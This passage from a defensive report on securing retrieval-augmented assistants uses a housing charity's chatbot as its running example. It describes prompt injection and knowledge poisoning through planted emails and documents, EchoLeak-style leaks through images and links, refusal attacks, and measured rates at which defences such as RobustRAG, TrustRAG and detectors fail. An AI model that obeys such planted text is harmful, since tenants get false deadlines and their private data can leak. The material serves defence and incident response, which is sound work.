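The last column gives the share of questions that the system would answer correctly whatever the attacker wrote. It may also answer many of the others correctly, but this is not guaranteed. In tests with actual attacks on the short-answer questions, planted instructions succeeded 66% to 97% of the time against ordinary RAG and 5% to 15% of the time against RobustRAG. False statements made by PoisonedRAG's method succeeded 37% to 80% of the time against ordinary RAG and 3% to 15% of the time against RobustRAG. RobustRAG therefore offers some protection against false statements, which guards and training against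 planted instructions do not.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer. It was also somewhat worse at writing biographies, which requires longer answers. The models date from 2023 and each test set had 100 questions or fewer, so the percentages are only a rough guide to current systems. The arithmetic of the vote, however, applies to any model.

### When few passages contain the truth

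Xiang and colleagues found that guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. They point out that even a person couldn't reliably find the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones. Later work makes a similar assumption that malicious passages are in the minority. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines results from small samples of the retrieved texts, uses one malicious text among eight in its default test.

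The charity's local questions often fail this condition without any effort from the attacker. Suppose a tenant asks when the council's hardship fund closes, and only a planted email among the ten passages mentions a date. The model answers "I don't know" for the other nine, and RobustRAG leaves those answers out of the count. For short answers, a keyword must then appear in at least

min(0.2n, 3)

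of the remaining answers, where n is how many there are. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so the software discards a false date that only one passage supports. With five answers or fewer, one appearance is enough and the filter removes nothing. The tenant would get the date from the email.

Separating the passages also makes it harder to combine facts. To work out whether an adult son affects a tenant's help with the rent, the model may need a rule from one page and an amount from another. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and answering each separately.

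The system can put several passages in each group to give the model more context, but this leaves fewer votes. With one model, groups of three passages removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on ordinary questions but weakened the guarantee.

The charity would do better to group passages by source. Otherwise, a stranger who sends four emails with the same false date could get four votes. Giving the whole inbox a single vote would prevent this. RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the search ranking, so the published results don't show how well grouping by source would work.

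### Defences that also introduce false answers

A defence can stop some attacks and cause others to succeed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, looked for both effects by saving four answers to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. The net benefit of a defence is

N = P − J

where P is the share of questions for which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and J is the share for which that answer appears only once the defence is switched on. A report that counts only prevented attacks leaves out J.

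TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. One test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, five retrieved passages per question and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. With one planted passage per question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs but introduced it into 20 others. The number of outputs containing that answer stayed at 60, so the defence appeared to achieve nothing.

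But the researchers had counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the output. When they read all 40 pairs of outputs that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. By this count, TrustRAG prevented ten more successful attacks than it introduced.

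Dahal and Xiong also had a language model judge whether each output endorsed the false answer. With one planted passage, TrustRAG lowered endorsement from 35% to 11% on HotpotQA. A simpler defence, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

A sentence like this made the answers worse in these tests, and it doesn't tell the model which passage is unreliable. The charity's office manager could easily add one to the assistant's standing instructions without expecting any harm. The tests used one fairly small model, so other models may react differently, but she has no reason to rely on such a sentence for protection without testing it.

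Some of the fall in endorsement with TrustRAG may come from vague answers, which don't repeat the false claim but don't help the user either. When Dahal and Xiong gave TrustRAG 200 questions with no planted passages, the judge couldn't decide whether 147 of the HotpotQA answers were correct. They also adapted the defences to run in one common system, so their results may differ from those of the original versions.

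The researchers separately tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual, for example when there is a large gap between them. They set the detectors to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, the two detectors they focused on each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out from genuine ones, while five fill all the retrieval slots and have similar scores. Even with one planted passage, these detectors caught only about half the successful attacks on Natural Questions.

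Voting had the same weakness. With five planted passages, Dahal and Xiong's adapted version of RobustRAG gave the false answer to 71% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 10% for TrustRAG on the same questions. TrustRAG can fall back on what the model learned in training, but this is unlikely to help with a question about a local closing date.

### Limiting what a manipulated model can reach

An operator who can't be sure that the model will resist a planted document can restrict what the model is able to do after reading it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach for a "confusable deputy". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of the principle, which is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful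 action.

**Permissions.** The retriever should search only documents that the current user is allowed to read. If a tenant emails the charity about her debts, the software can restrict that email to her adviser's searches. It has to do this before the model receives any passages, because the model might ignore an instruction to keep the email secret. Permissions limit what can leak but don't prevent leaks, as EchoLeak showed.

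Under the principle of **least privilege**, the model should have only the tools and access its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot that can cancel orders. The shop can require the customer to log in and limit the chatbot to that customer's orders, so that even a fully manipulated model cannot cancel anyone else's. The charity's assistant doesn't need to send emails, edit the corpus or open web pages that the nightly job hasn't already indexed.

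**Human approval.** Software can ask a person to confirm each risky action, such as sending an email. This works if the person can see exactly what will happen and has time to consider it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that a message can contain hidden characters that even a careful reader would miss. An operator should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the recipient and the full text in each request.

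**Links and images.** An answer can leak data even if the model has no tools. When a chat window displays an image from another website, the user's browser contacts that website, and the request can carry private data. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. The software that displays the answer can refuse to load outside images and remove any link that isn't on a short list of approved links. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's filters for both failed, so an operator shouldn't rely on such filters alone. The charity's assistant only needs to link to its sources, so the software can take those addresses from the index and delete any address the model writes.

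To steal data with a planted document, an attacker needs a model that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A system that never combines all three in the same task is much harder to steal from, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

The charity's inbox supplies two of the three, because it contains tenants' private details and messages from strangers. The answers can supply the third through an outside image or link, or by showing one tenant's details to another. Blocking outside images and links closes only some of these routes. Removing the inbox from the public assistant's corpus would take away the private data and some of the untrusted content. But the rule protects secrets, not the accuracy of the answers.

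### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Some assistants do need tools. Suppose the charity builds a second assistant for its advisers that can send emails, and an adviser asks it to summarise the council's latest letter and send the summary to her manager. If the same model reads the letter and controls the email tool, an instruction in the letter could make it send something else to someone else.

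*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The adviser's request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and plans three actions: find the letter, have it summarised, and send the summary to the manager.
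2. Ordinary software finds the letter and stores it under the name LETTER.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter and writes a summary, which the software stores as SUMMARY.
4. The privileged model asks the software to send SUMMARY to the manager. It knows the name SUMMARY but never sees the text.

If the letter contains an instruction to forward tenants' files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The instruction could still make the summary false or empty.

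The division also leaves a gap when a detail of the action comes from untrusted text. If the adviser asks the assistant to send a tenant's file to the address given in the letter, the plan matches her request, but whoever wrote the letter chooses the recipient.

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a 2025 design, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a small program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. Another program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the operator's policy. In the adviser's case, the tag on the tenant's file would list the people allowed to read it. If the address in the letter belonged to nobody on that list, the interpreter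 would refuse to send the file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which several AI agents share a task. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The researchers had switched off the policy checks, so the improvement came from separating the plan from the data. They also found that protecting each agent does not guarantee protection for the whole group. Their extended version, which records where data came from when one agent passes it to another, reduced the rate to 0.0%. It completed fewer tasks than an unprotected system, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

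The loss can be much larger when the planner needs to see what is happening. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model can't look at the screen, because a web page on it might contain planted text, so it has to plan in advance for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in an earlier test with text-based tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

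### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security method. As *Flowsh* (2026) describes it, software labels the inputs, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read it.

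Suppose the advisers' assistant summarises a tenant's case file together with an email from another agency. The file is trusted, and the adviser and her manager may read it. The email is untrusted, and the adviser and a volunteer may read it. The summary is therefore untrusted, and its permitted readers are

{adviser, manager} ∩ {adviser, volunteer} = {adviser}

FIDES can then apply two rules. A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data has not influenced it, and data may go only to people on the data's list of readers. Here the first rule would stop the assistant from changing the tenant's record on the basis of the email, and the second would stop it from sending the summary to the manager or the volunteer.

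Applied simply, these rules would make an assistant almost useless, because everything it did after reading one outside email would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name, as in the dual-model pattern. If the planner needs information from the text, it can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A "yes" or "no" is too short to contain an instruction, so the operator can allow the planner to use the answer, though it may still be wrong.

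Costa and colleagues measured how much the protection reduced task completion, using GPT-4o on 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
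| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

In the attack tests, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. None succeeded against FIDES with the rules switched on, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The rules also cut the number of completed tasks in banking and Slack by nearly half.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so the second kind of failure is probably less common with current ones.

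### What suits an assistant that only answers questions

Most of these designs protect actions rather than answers. By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as having no consequences and checks only tool calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar limit in dual-model agents, where an injection can't add a tool call and can "only make an answer wrong". For the charity's public assistant, a wrong answer is the main harm.

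| Measure | What it limits | Value for the charity's public assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers and a vote | The influence of a minority of passages | Useful for national rules, but not when one document is the only source |
| Retrieval restricted by permissions | Leaks of other people's data | Essential for as long as the inbox is in the corpus |
| Least privilege | Harmful actions | High, and free if the assistant has no tools |
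| Human approval | Harmful actions | Low, because there are no actions to approve |
| Blocked links and images | Leaks and fraudulent links | High, if the platform offers it |
| Dual-model design, CaMeL or information-flow control | Harmful actions and leaks through tools | Low, unless the assistant gains tools |

Researchers have paid less attention to defending the answer itself. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) analysed 43 publications on RAG security in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Of these, 31 concentrated on attacks and nine on defences. They found gaps in the coverage of threats to output integrity, the category that includes a false closing date.

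FIDES can be set to check replies as well as tool calls, but a rule against untrusted influence would block every answer based on an email or an open web page. The charity could get almost the same result by removing those sources from the corpus. Labels would be more useful for deciding how to present an answer. For example, the software could quote an untrusted passage instead of letting the model restate it as the charity's advice.

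Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version of this for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The model finds the relevant lines, and the software displays them exactly as written. The model therefore can't invent a dose, even if a planted instruction tells it to, but it might still leave out a warning. In the charity's assistant, a planted email could no longer change how the model describes the official guidance, but the software would still quote the email's false date if the model selected that line. Tenants would also lose the plain-language explanation that makes the assistant useful, and a farmer who needs an answer in Swahili would get little from an exact quotation in English.

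Another of their designs lets a model read each document separately but restricts what it can pass on. They suggest it for summarising product reviews, so that a planted instruction in one review can't affect another product's summary. The charity could use the same method for closing dates. A model with no tools would read each passage and return either a date or "none", and ordinary software would compare the results. An instruction in one email couldn't alter the dates taken from other passages or add a phone number to the answer.

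The office manager would then have to decide how many sources must agree before the assistant gives a date. If one is enough, a planted email can supply a false date whenever no other source mentions the fund. If the assistant needs two independent sources, a stranger can't meet the requirement by email alone, but the assistant will also withhold a true date that appears only on the council's page. The manager could instead require one source and have the assistant decline to answer whenever two disagree. The assistant would then give the council's date on most days. A planted email with a different date could stop it from answering, but could no longer replace the council's date.

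## What does responding to a manipulated answer involve?

Some planted documents will get past whatever rules the housing charity sets. Someone then has to find each one, remove it and correct the answers it changed. Incident response is the planned process for doing this, and much of it depends on records the assistant must have kept before anything went wrong.

### The standard response cycle

The usual starting point is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), revised in April 2025. It divides incident response into six functions. Govern (set policy and responsibilities), Identify (understand the risks) and Protect (put safeguards in place) are preparation. Detect (find and analyse possible attacks), Respond (act on an incident) and Recover (restore whatever it affected) are the response itself.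 Lessons from any function can change the others at any time.

The previous edition, from 2012, set out a four-phase cycle that ended with a review. Incidents were rarer then, and organisations usually finished dealing with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait for lessons from an incident. The new edition also drops detailed instructions, because they vary too much and change too often for one publication, so an operator has to look elsewhere for advice on RAG.

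Their definition of an incident includes any unauthorised event that exposes information, corrupts it or makes it unavailable, or is about to. A planted email with a false closing date fits because it corrupts information. A council officer who mistypes the date probably hasn't caused an incident, but the error misleads tenants just the same. The charity therefore shouldn't wait to establish a motive before correcting the answer.

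### How a planted document changes the work

A manipulated answer is caused by ordinary text. After a conventional break-in, responders isolate a computer, an account or part of a network. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, points out that these units don't suit AI systems. An operator who can't isolate one file in a RAG system may have to shut down the whole assistant. The institute also warns that it can be hard to tell whether the cause is contaminated data, a faulty outside service or the model's own hallucination. Routine quality checks don't flag the answer, because the planted email supports it.

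The fault may not repeat either. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from a project of the standards body OASIS, calls for operators to preserve the exact output. Suppose a planted email produces the false date in 30% of answers. If the charity's office manager asks the question five times, the chance that she never sees the false date is

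0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

She could easily conclude that the tenant had misread the answer. The nightly indexing job may also have changed the corpus since the tenant asked.

The largest difference concerns who is harmed. Deleting the email fixes the software and protects the next tenant, but the response must also help those who have already written the wrong date on a calendar and the neighbours they told.

### From the first complaint to the last correction

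Suppose a stranger's email gives the closing date of the council's hardship fund as 28 March, when the correct date is 14 March. On 11 March a tenant phones the charity to ask which date is right, because the assistant told her 28 March and the council's website has 14 March. Each step of the charity's response needs a record that already exists.

| Step | Record the charity needs |
|---|---|
| Confirm the answer | The question and exact answer, with the time and a conversation number |
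| Find the passages behind it | Identifiers and versions of every passage the model received |
| Check for other causes | Versions of the model and the standing instructions |
| Withdraw the source | Each document's origin, sender and indexing date |
| Clear the index, caches and memory | A list of the copies the software made from each document |
| Identify who received the answer | Past answers, searchable by passage identifier and by text |
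| Correct and notify | Contact details, or another way to reach users |
| Add the case to the tests | The current test questions and their latest results |

**Confirming the answer.** The adviser who takes the call checks the date with the council, using the phone number on the charity's own list, and the office manager opens the stored answer. Asking the assistant again is a poor substitute, for the reason given above.

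With three days left before the fund closes, the manager has to correct the answer before she investigates it. She can make the software show a fixed message with the council's date whenever someone asks about the fund. If the platform doesn't allow this, she may have to switch the assistant off. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to state who has the authority to shut systems down. In a charity of five people, at least two should have that authority, since one may be on holiday.

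**Finding the passages.** Later steps can destroy evidence, although the fixed message does not. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to copy the evidence, including the state of the vector database, before containing the problem. The manager saves the logs, the passages and the original email with its technical headers. She then reads the five passages the model received and finds 28 March in only one.

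If the log lists only the sources the answer cited, the email may be missing from it. She could then search the corpus for "28 March". That works for a distinctive date, but it wouldn't find a document that had made the assistant refuse to answer. If none of the passages contains the false date, the version records help because they may show, for instance, that a supplier changed the model that week or a colleague edited the standing instructions.

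**Withdrawing the source.** The manager quarantines the email so staff can still examine it but the retriever can't use it. She also checks everything else from the same sender, and any other document that gives 28 March, since the sender may have sent more emails under different names.

The charity has to delete the email from the index, and either delete it from the inbox too or put it on a list that the nightly job skips. Deleting it only from the inbox leaves its passages and vectors in the index. If it is deleted only from the index, the job may add it again from the inbox.

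Some platforms also keep a cache of recent answers, which the software reuses for repeated questions, and a memory, which carries notes from one conversation into later ones. A cached answer could still give 28 March after the charity deletes the email. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings. For systems with memory, it also lists resetting the memory and purging conversation history as ways to contain a problem. The charity should export the conversation history before purging it, because it may be the only record of who received the false date.

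To check the repair, the manager asks about the fund in several wordings and looks at the passages the system retrieves. Reading the answers alone is less reliable, because the email might still be in the index without having affected those answers.

Staff can identify who received the manipulated answer by searching the logs for the email's passage identifier. This finds every conversation in which the system retrieved that passage, however the tenant worded the question. Some of those answers will have given the right date or no date, so someone has to read them. A second search, for the false date, catches cached answers, which may have no retrieval record. Entries from the charity's volunteers need special attention because a volunteer may have repeated one answer to several callers.

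**Correcting and notifying.** The message to tenants should give the right date, explain that the earlier answer was wrong and tell them how to apply before the 14th. The charity can explain prompt injection and knowledge poisoning later. Where it has no contact details, it can put a notice in the chat window and on its website, and ask other local advice agencies to pass it on. If the complaint had arrived after the 14th, the charity could have asked the council to accept late applications, using the stored answers as evidence of what tenants had been told.

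The platform's supplier needs to know as well. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can connect events across its customers. The supplier may therefore be able to protect others from the same attack, such as another charity that received the same email. The law may also require the charity to report what happened.

The manager adds the fund question, in several wordings, to the list of test questions she checks regularly. That would catch the same false date next year, but not a false date for a different fund. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, to find weaknesses in the system rather than to blame individuals. Here the review would probably trace the problem to the decision to index the inbox.

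### Logging and tenants' privacy

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve things to record for each exchange. The charity needs about half of them: the time, the conversation number, the question, the answer, the model version and the retrieved documents. It also needs the version of the standing instructions, which the coalition recommends tracking separately. Response times and token counts can reveal someone overloading the service, but they wouldn't help investigate a false date.

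The list also includes confidence scores, partly because a very low score can indicate that someone has interfered with the system. That signal is unreliable here, because Ren and colleagues found that a small model became more confident when it read planted passages.

A passage identifier is useful only if it leads to the text the model was given. If the council corrects a page and the nightly job overwrites the old copy, the log will point to a page that looks accurate. The charity therefore has to keep old versions for as long as it keeps the answers based on them.

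Tenants ask about debts, illness and violence at home, and a full log puts all of it in one place, where an attacker or a curious colleague could read it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends privacy controls on logged prompts and advises operators to set their data retention goals when they design the system. Only one or two people at the charity need access to the log.

The charity should keep its logs for longer than mistakes usually take to be discovered. Suppose a tenant asks about the fund on 1 March, applies on the 20th and is refused in mid-April. If the charity deletes log entries after 30 days, the answer will be gone by then, but keeping them for 90 days would cover this case. The charity could delete questions and contact details sooner than answers and passage identifiers. This would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because an answer can repeat what the tenant disclosed.

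Anonymous use protects a tenant who doesn't want anyone to know that she asked about eviction, but it means that nobody can call her if the answer turns out to be wrong. The charity could let users leave a phone number for corrections and store it separately. It could also print a reference number with each answer, which a tenant could enter later to see whether the charity has corrected the answer. That would require no personal details, though she would have to remember to check.

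### Tracing an answer to its sources automatically

Software can do part of the search for the responsible passages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It works in a loop:

1. The system's own retriever fetches the best-matching passages, five in the tests.
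2. A language model reads each passage and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. The software removes the passages that do and retrieves again.
4. It stops once it has found enough passages that the model judges harmless to fill the retriever's list.

Repeating the retrieval matters because a planted passage in sixth place moves up when the software removes one above it. In tests with three attacks on three public question sets, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly.

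Because the model does not account for whether the answer is true, an honest but outdated council page could get the same label as a planted email. The charity would want to withdraw either one, but the label is not evidence of an attack.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system from several of the same researchers that uses more than one kind of evidence. RAGOrigin first narrows the search. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into groups of five passages and has the model answer from each group alone. It stops when half the groups tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups give 28 March and the next two don't, it stops with 20 passages to examine.

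It then measures three things about each passage:

- **Embedding similarity** is how closely the passage's vector matches the question's vector. A planted passage has to match well to be retrieved.
- **Semantic correlation** is how well a language model can predict the question after reading the passage. This helps to exclude passages that the retriever matched by mistake.
- **Generation influence** is how probable the wrong answer becomes when the model has the question and only that passage.

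The last two use the same calculation. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Semantic correlation uses the tokens of the question, and generation influence uses those of the wrong answer. A score closer to zero means that the text was easier for the model to predict.

The three measures have different scales, so the software converts each result to the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the average for the passages being examined. The average of the three converted results is the passage's responsibility score. Suppose the planted email scores 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1, for an average of 1.4. The council's page might match the question just as well but make the answer "28 March" unlikely, and score 1.2, 0.9 and −0.6, for an average of 0.5. A clustering program then divides the passages into two groups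 by score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

The researchers compared both systems on nine attacks, five that aimed to produce a particular wrong answer and four that aimed to produce a refusal. The first three rows of the table cover two question sets, and the last two rows cover five sets.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages missed, wrong-answer attacks | 0–1% | 0% |
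| Planted passages missed, refusal attacks | 54–87% | 0% |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Attack success after removal, wrong-answer attacks | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Attack success after removal, refusal attacks | 55–97% | 0% |

If an operator relied on RAGForensics after a refusal attack, the assistant would probably keep refusing. RAGOrigin also remained accurate when users worded the question differently, when new documents had been added to the corpus since the wrong answer, and when the researchers deleted every text containing the right answer. The last result is encouraging for the hardship fund, where a planted email may be the only source. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in fees for the commercial model.

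These tests were favourable in some ways. The attacker normally planted five passages per question, and on one question set, 50% to 64% of the passages examined were genuine. The charity might have one planted email among 20 genuine passages, which is a different problem for a program that looks for two groups.

The clustering step also always produces a higher-scoring group, so RAGOrigin will flag texts even if nobody has planted any. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the model is probably at fault. This check correctly identified 97% of errors that had occurred without an attack. It wouldn't distinguish a planted email from a council page with last year's date, because the model would be unlikely to produce either date without the documents.

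Neither system can begin until someone reports an error. Most manipulated answers may never reach the tracing software because people rarely notice them. RAGOrigin also assumes that the report is honest. An attacker could report a correct answer as false to make the operator delete genuine documents, so the researchers recommend that a person check before anything is removed. The charity's call to the council is one such check. RAGOrigin handles single questions, not conversations, and doesn't cover attacks that cause errors without aiming at a particular answer.

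The office manager couldn't install either system on her no-code platform, although its supplier could. She hardly needs them for one complaint, because if the log lists the five passages the model was given, she can read them herself in a few minutes. Automatic tracing would be more useful to an operator with thousands of complaints, or when several planted passages rank just below the retriever's cut-off.

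### What the published guides offer a five-person charity

In *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the areas considered. The ranking concerns AI security as a whole, particularly the most advanced systems, so it only indirectly supports a charity's written response plan. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists incident response for adaptive language-model systems among the problems that current research leaves under-specified.

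The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most specific advice on retrieved content. Its framework covers logging the documents retrieved, quarantining a data source, validating retrieval results and rebuilding embeddings. The coalition's *Defending AI Systems* describes playbooks, including one for RAG poisoning, with steps for detection, triage, containment and recovery. The playbooks are intended for security operations teams and use a standard format for security workflows.

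The charity has five employees and no such team. The coalition suggests a response group that includes AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business representatives and communications specialists. It also recommends practice discussions every quarter.

Japan's AI Safety Institute expects small organisations to use its guide within realistic limits. The guide's most useful idea for the charity is that an operator should be able to trace an answer to its source data and isolate the faulty part without stopping everything else. But the guide is a conceptual framework that leaves detailed procedures to later publications. Nelson and colleagues cover organisations of any size without giving instructions for RAG, and they refer readers to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for examples of general playbooks. CISA's separate AI collaboration playbook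 covers sharing information about incidents, which helps only after an operator has found one.

According to State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook*, OWASP's generative AI project released another guide in July 2025, but neither it nor the guides from NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI suit a company of 200 to 500 people without a dedicated response team. A charity of five people is even further from the guides' intended readers.

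It could still carry out most of the worked example, because the hardest parts are advice work and not computing. Its advisers already know how to confirm a date with a council, contact tenants and argue for a late application. A plan of one or two pages would be enough if it contained:

- the names of the two people who can switch the assistant off, with instructions for doing it;
- phone numbers for the supplier, the council and someone outside the charity who can help with a security problem;
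- the location of the logs and the date on which the platform deletes them;
- a draft correction notice with gaps for the wrong answer, the right answer and what to do next.

Using outside help is normal. Nelson and colleagues describe incident handlers who may be employees, contractors or people from a partner organisation who are available when needed. The supplier would have to clear the index and caches and search past answers by passage, unless the platform lets the manager do this herself. The contract should commit the supplier to this work and set a deadline for it, because a reply within five working days would have come too late for a fund that closed in three.

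The manager could test the plan in an hour by choosing a harmless answer from two months ago, pretending it was wrong, and trying to find everyone who received it. If the platform has already deleted the log, she'll learn that before a tenant's application depends on the log.

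## How many organisations are prepared to respond, and what must they do?

Only 19% of UK charities and 25% of UK businesses have a formal plan for responding to security incidents of any kind, and AI-specific plans are probably much rarer. Operators have few legal duties when an assistant gives a manipulated answer, because reporting rules mostly cover leaked personal data or severe harm.

### What the surveys asked

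DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the best source on small organisations. It uses a random sample of UK businesses and registered charities, including firms with fewer than ten staff, and weights the results to represent both groups. It excludes sole traders and most public bodies, so it doesn't cover councils or the operator of GOV.UK Chat.

*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) presents a poll by ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security staff. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises an annual study of organisations that have suffered a data breach.

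| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, August to December 2025 | A formal incident response plan | 25% of businesses and 19% of charities have one |
| DSIT | Those using, adopting or actively considering AI | "Specific cyber security practices or processes" to manage the risks of AI | 24% of businesses and 27% of charities have them |
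| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals worldwide | A documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, with regular tests | 12% have one |
| IBM | 602 organisations with a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | A policy for governing AI | 32% have a finished one |

None of these questions was about assistants that answer the public. DSIT's interviewers asked about AI tools "within your organisation", so a respondent could have been thinking of staff who draft letters with ChatGPT. IBM's figure is about governance, such as who may approve a new AI tool. An organisation could have a finished governance policy but no plan for responding when an assistant gives a wrong answer.

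### Missing, silent and untested plans

Large organisations are much more likely than small ones to have an incident response plan. In DSIT's survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten staff. Among high-income charities the figure was 49%, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2026* (2026). A housing charity with five employees therefore probably has no formal plan, though it may have part of one, since 31% of charities had assigned incident roles to named people and 28% had written guidance on whom to notify.

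DSIT did not ask whether existing plans mention AI, but it did ask about security practices for AI, which would include a plan for AI incidents. About 27% of the charities using or considering AI had such practices, so no more than about that share can have a plan. The true share is probably much lower, because a rule against pasting tenants' details into a chatbot would also count as a practice. The 27% figure is based on only a quarter of the charities surveyed, so its margin of error is roughly six percentage points. Some of those charities were only considering AI and had little reason to prepare yet.

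Few organisations test their shutdown process. In ISACA's *The AI security gap*, 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process that it tested regularly, and 39% didn't know whether it had one. About half had a process that wasn't tested regularly, an incomplete one or none. Some of the 39% may work for organisations with a good plan that they have never seen. However, the poll may overstate how prepared small charities are, because it covers organisations that employ IT auditors, which are likely to be better prepared.

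In an earlier release from the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Among 681 respondents in Europe, 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

The charity's office manager may be able to halt the assistant in minutes by removing the chat window from the website, but this would not correct a false date that tenants already have. Another of ISACA's questions is closer to what she would need to do. Only 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. These answers measure confidence, which is weak evidence of ability.

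Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 35% of the 602 organisations in IBM's study had no AI governance policy and 33% were still writing one. In the previous year's study, 37% had a finished policy, but each year's study uses different organisations. The researchers chose the sample by judgement, and it leans towards organisations with stronger security programmes. The figures therefore describe only the organisations studied and can't be used to estimate a rate for all operators.

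The evidence therefore suggests that AI-specific incident response is uncommon in general. It includes no percentage for operators of public advice assistants, and neither the 12% nor the 27% can be used as one.

### What organisations did after real incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined news reports of what organisations and others did after AI incidents, whereas surveys record what people think their organisation could do. They collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, with one article per entry, and used a language model to identify the responses. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

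The researchers started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, drawn up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions;
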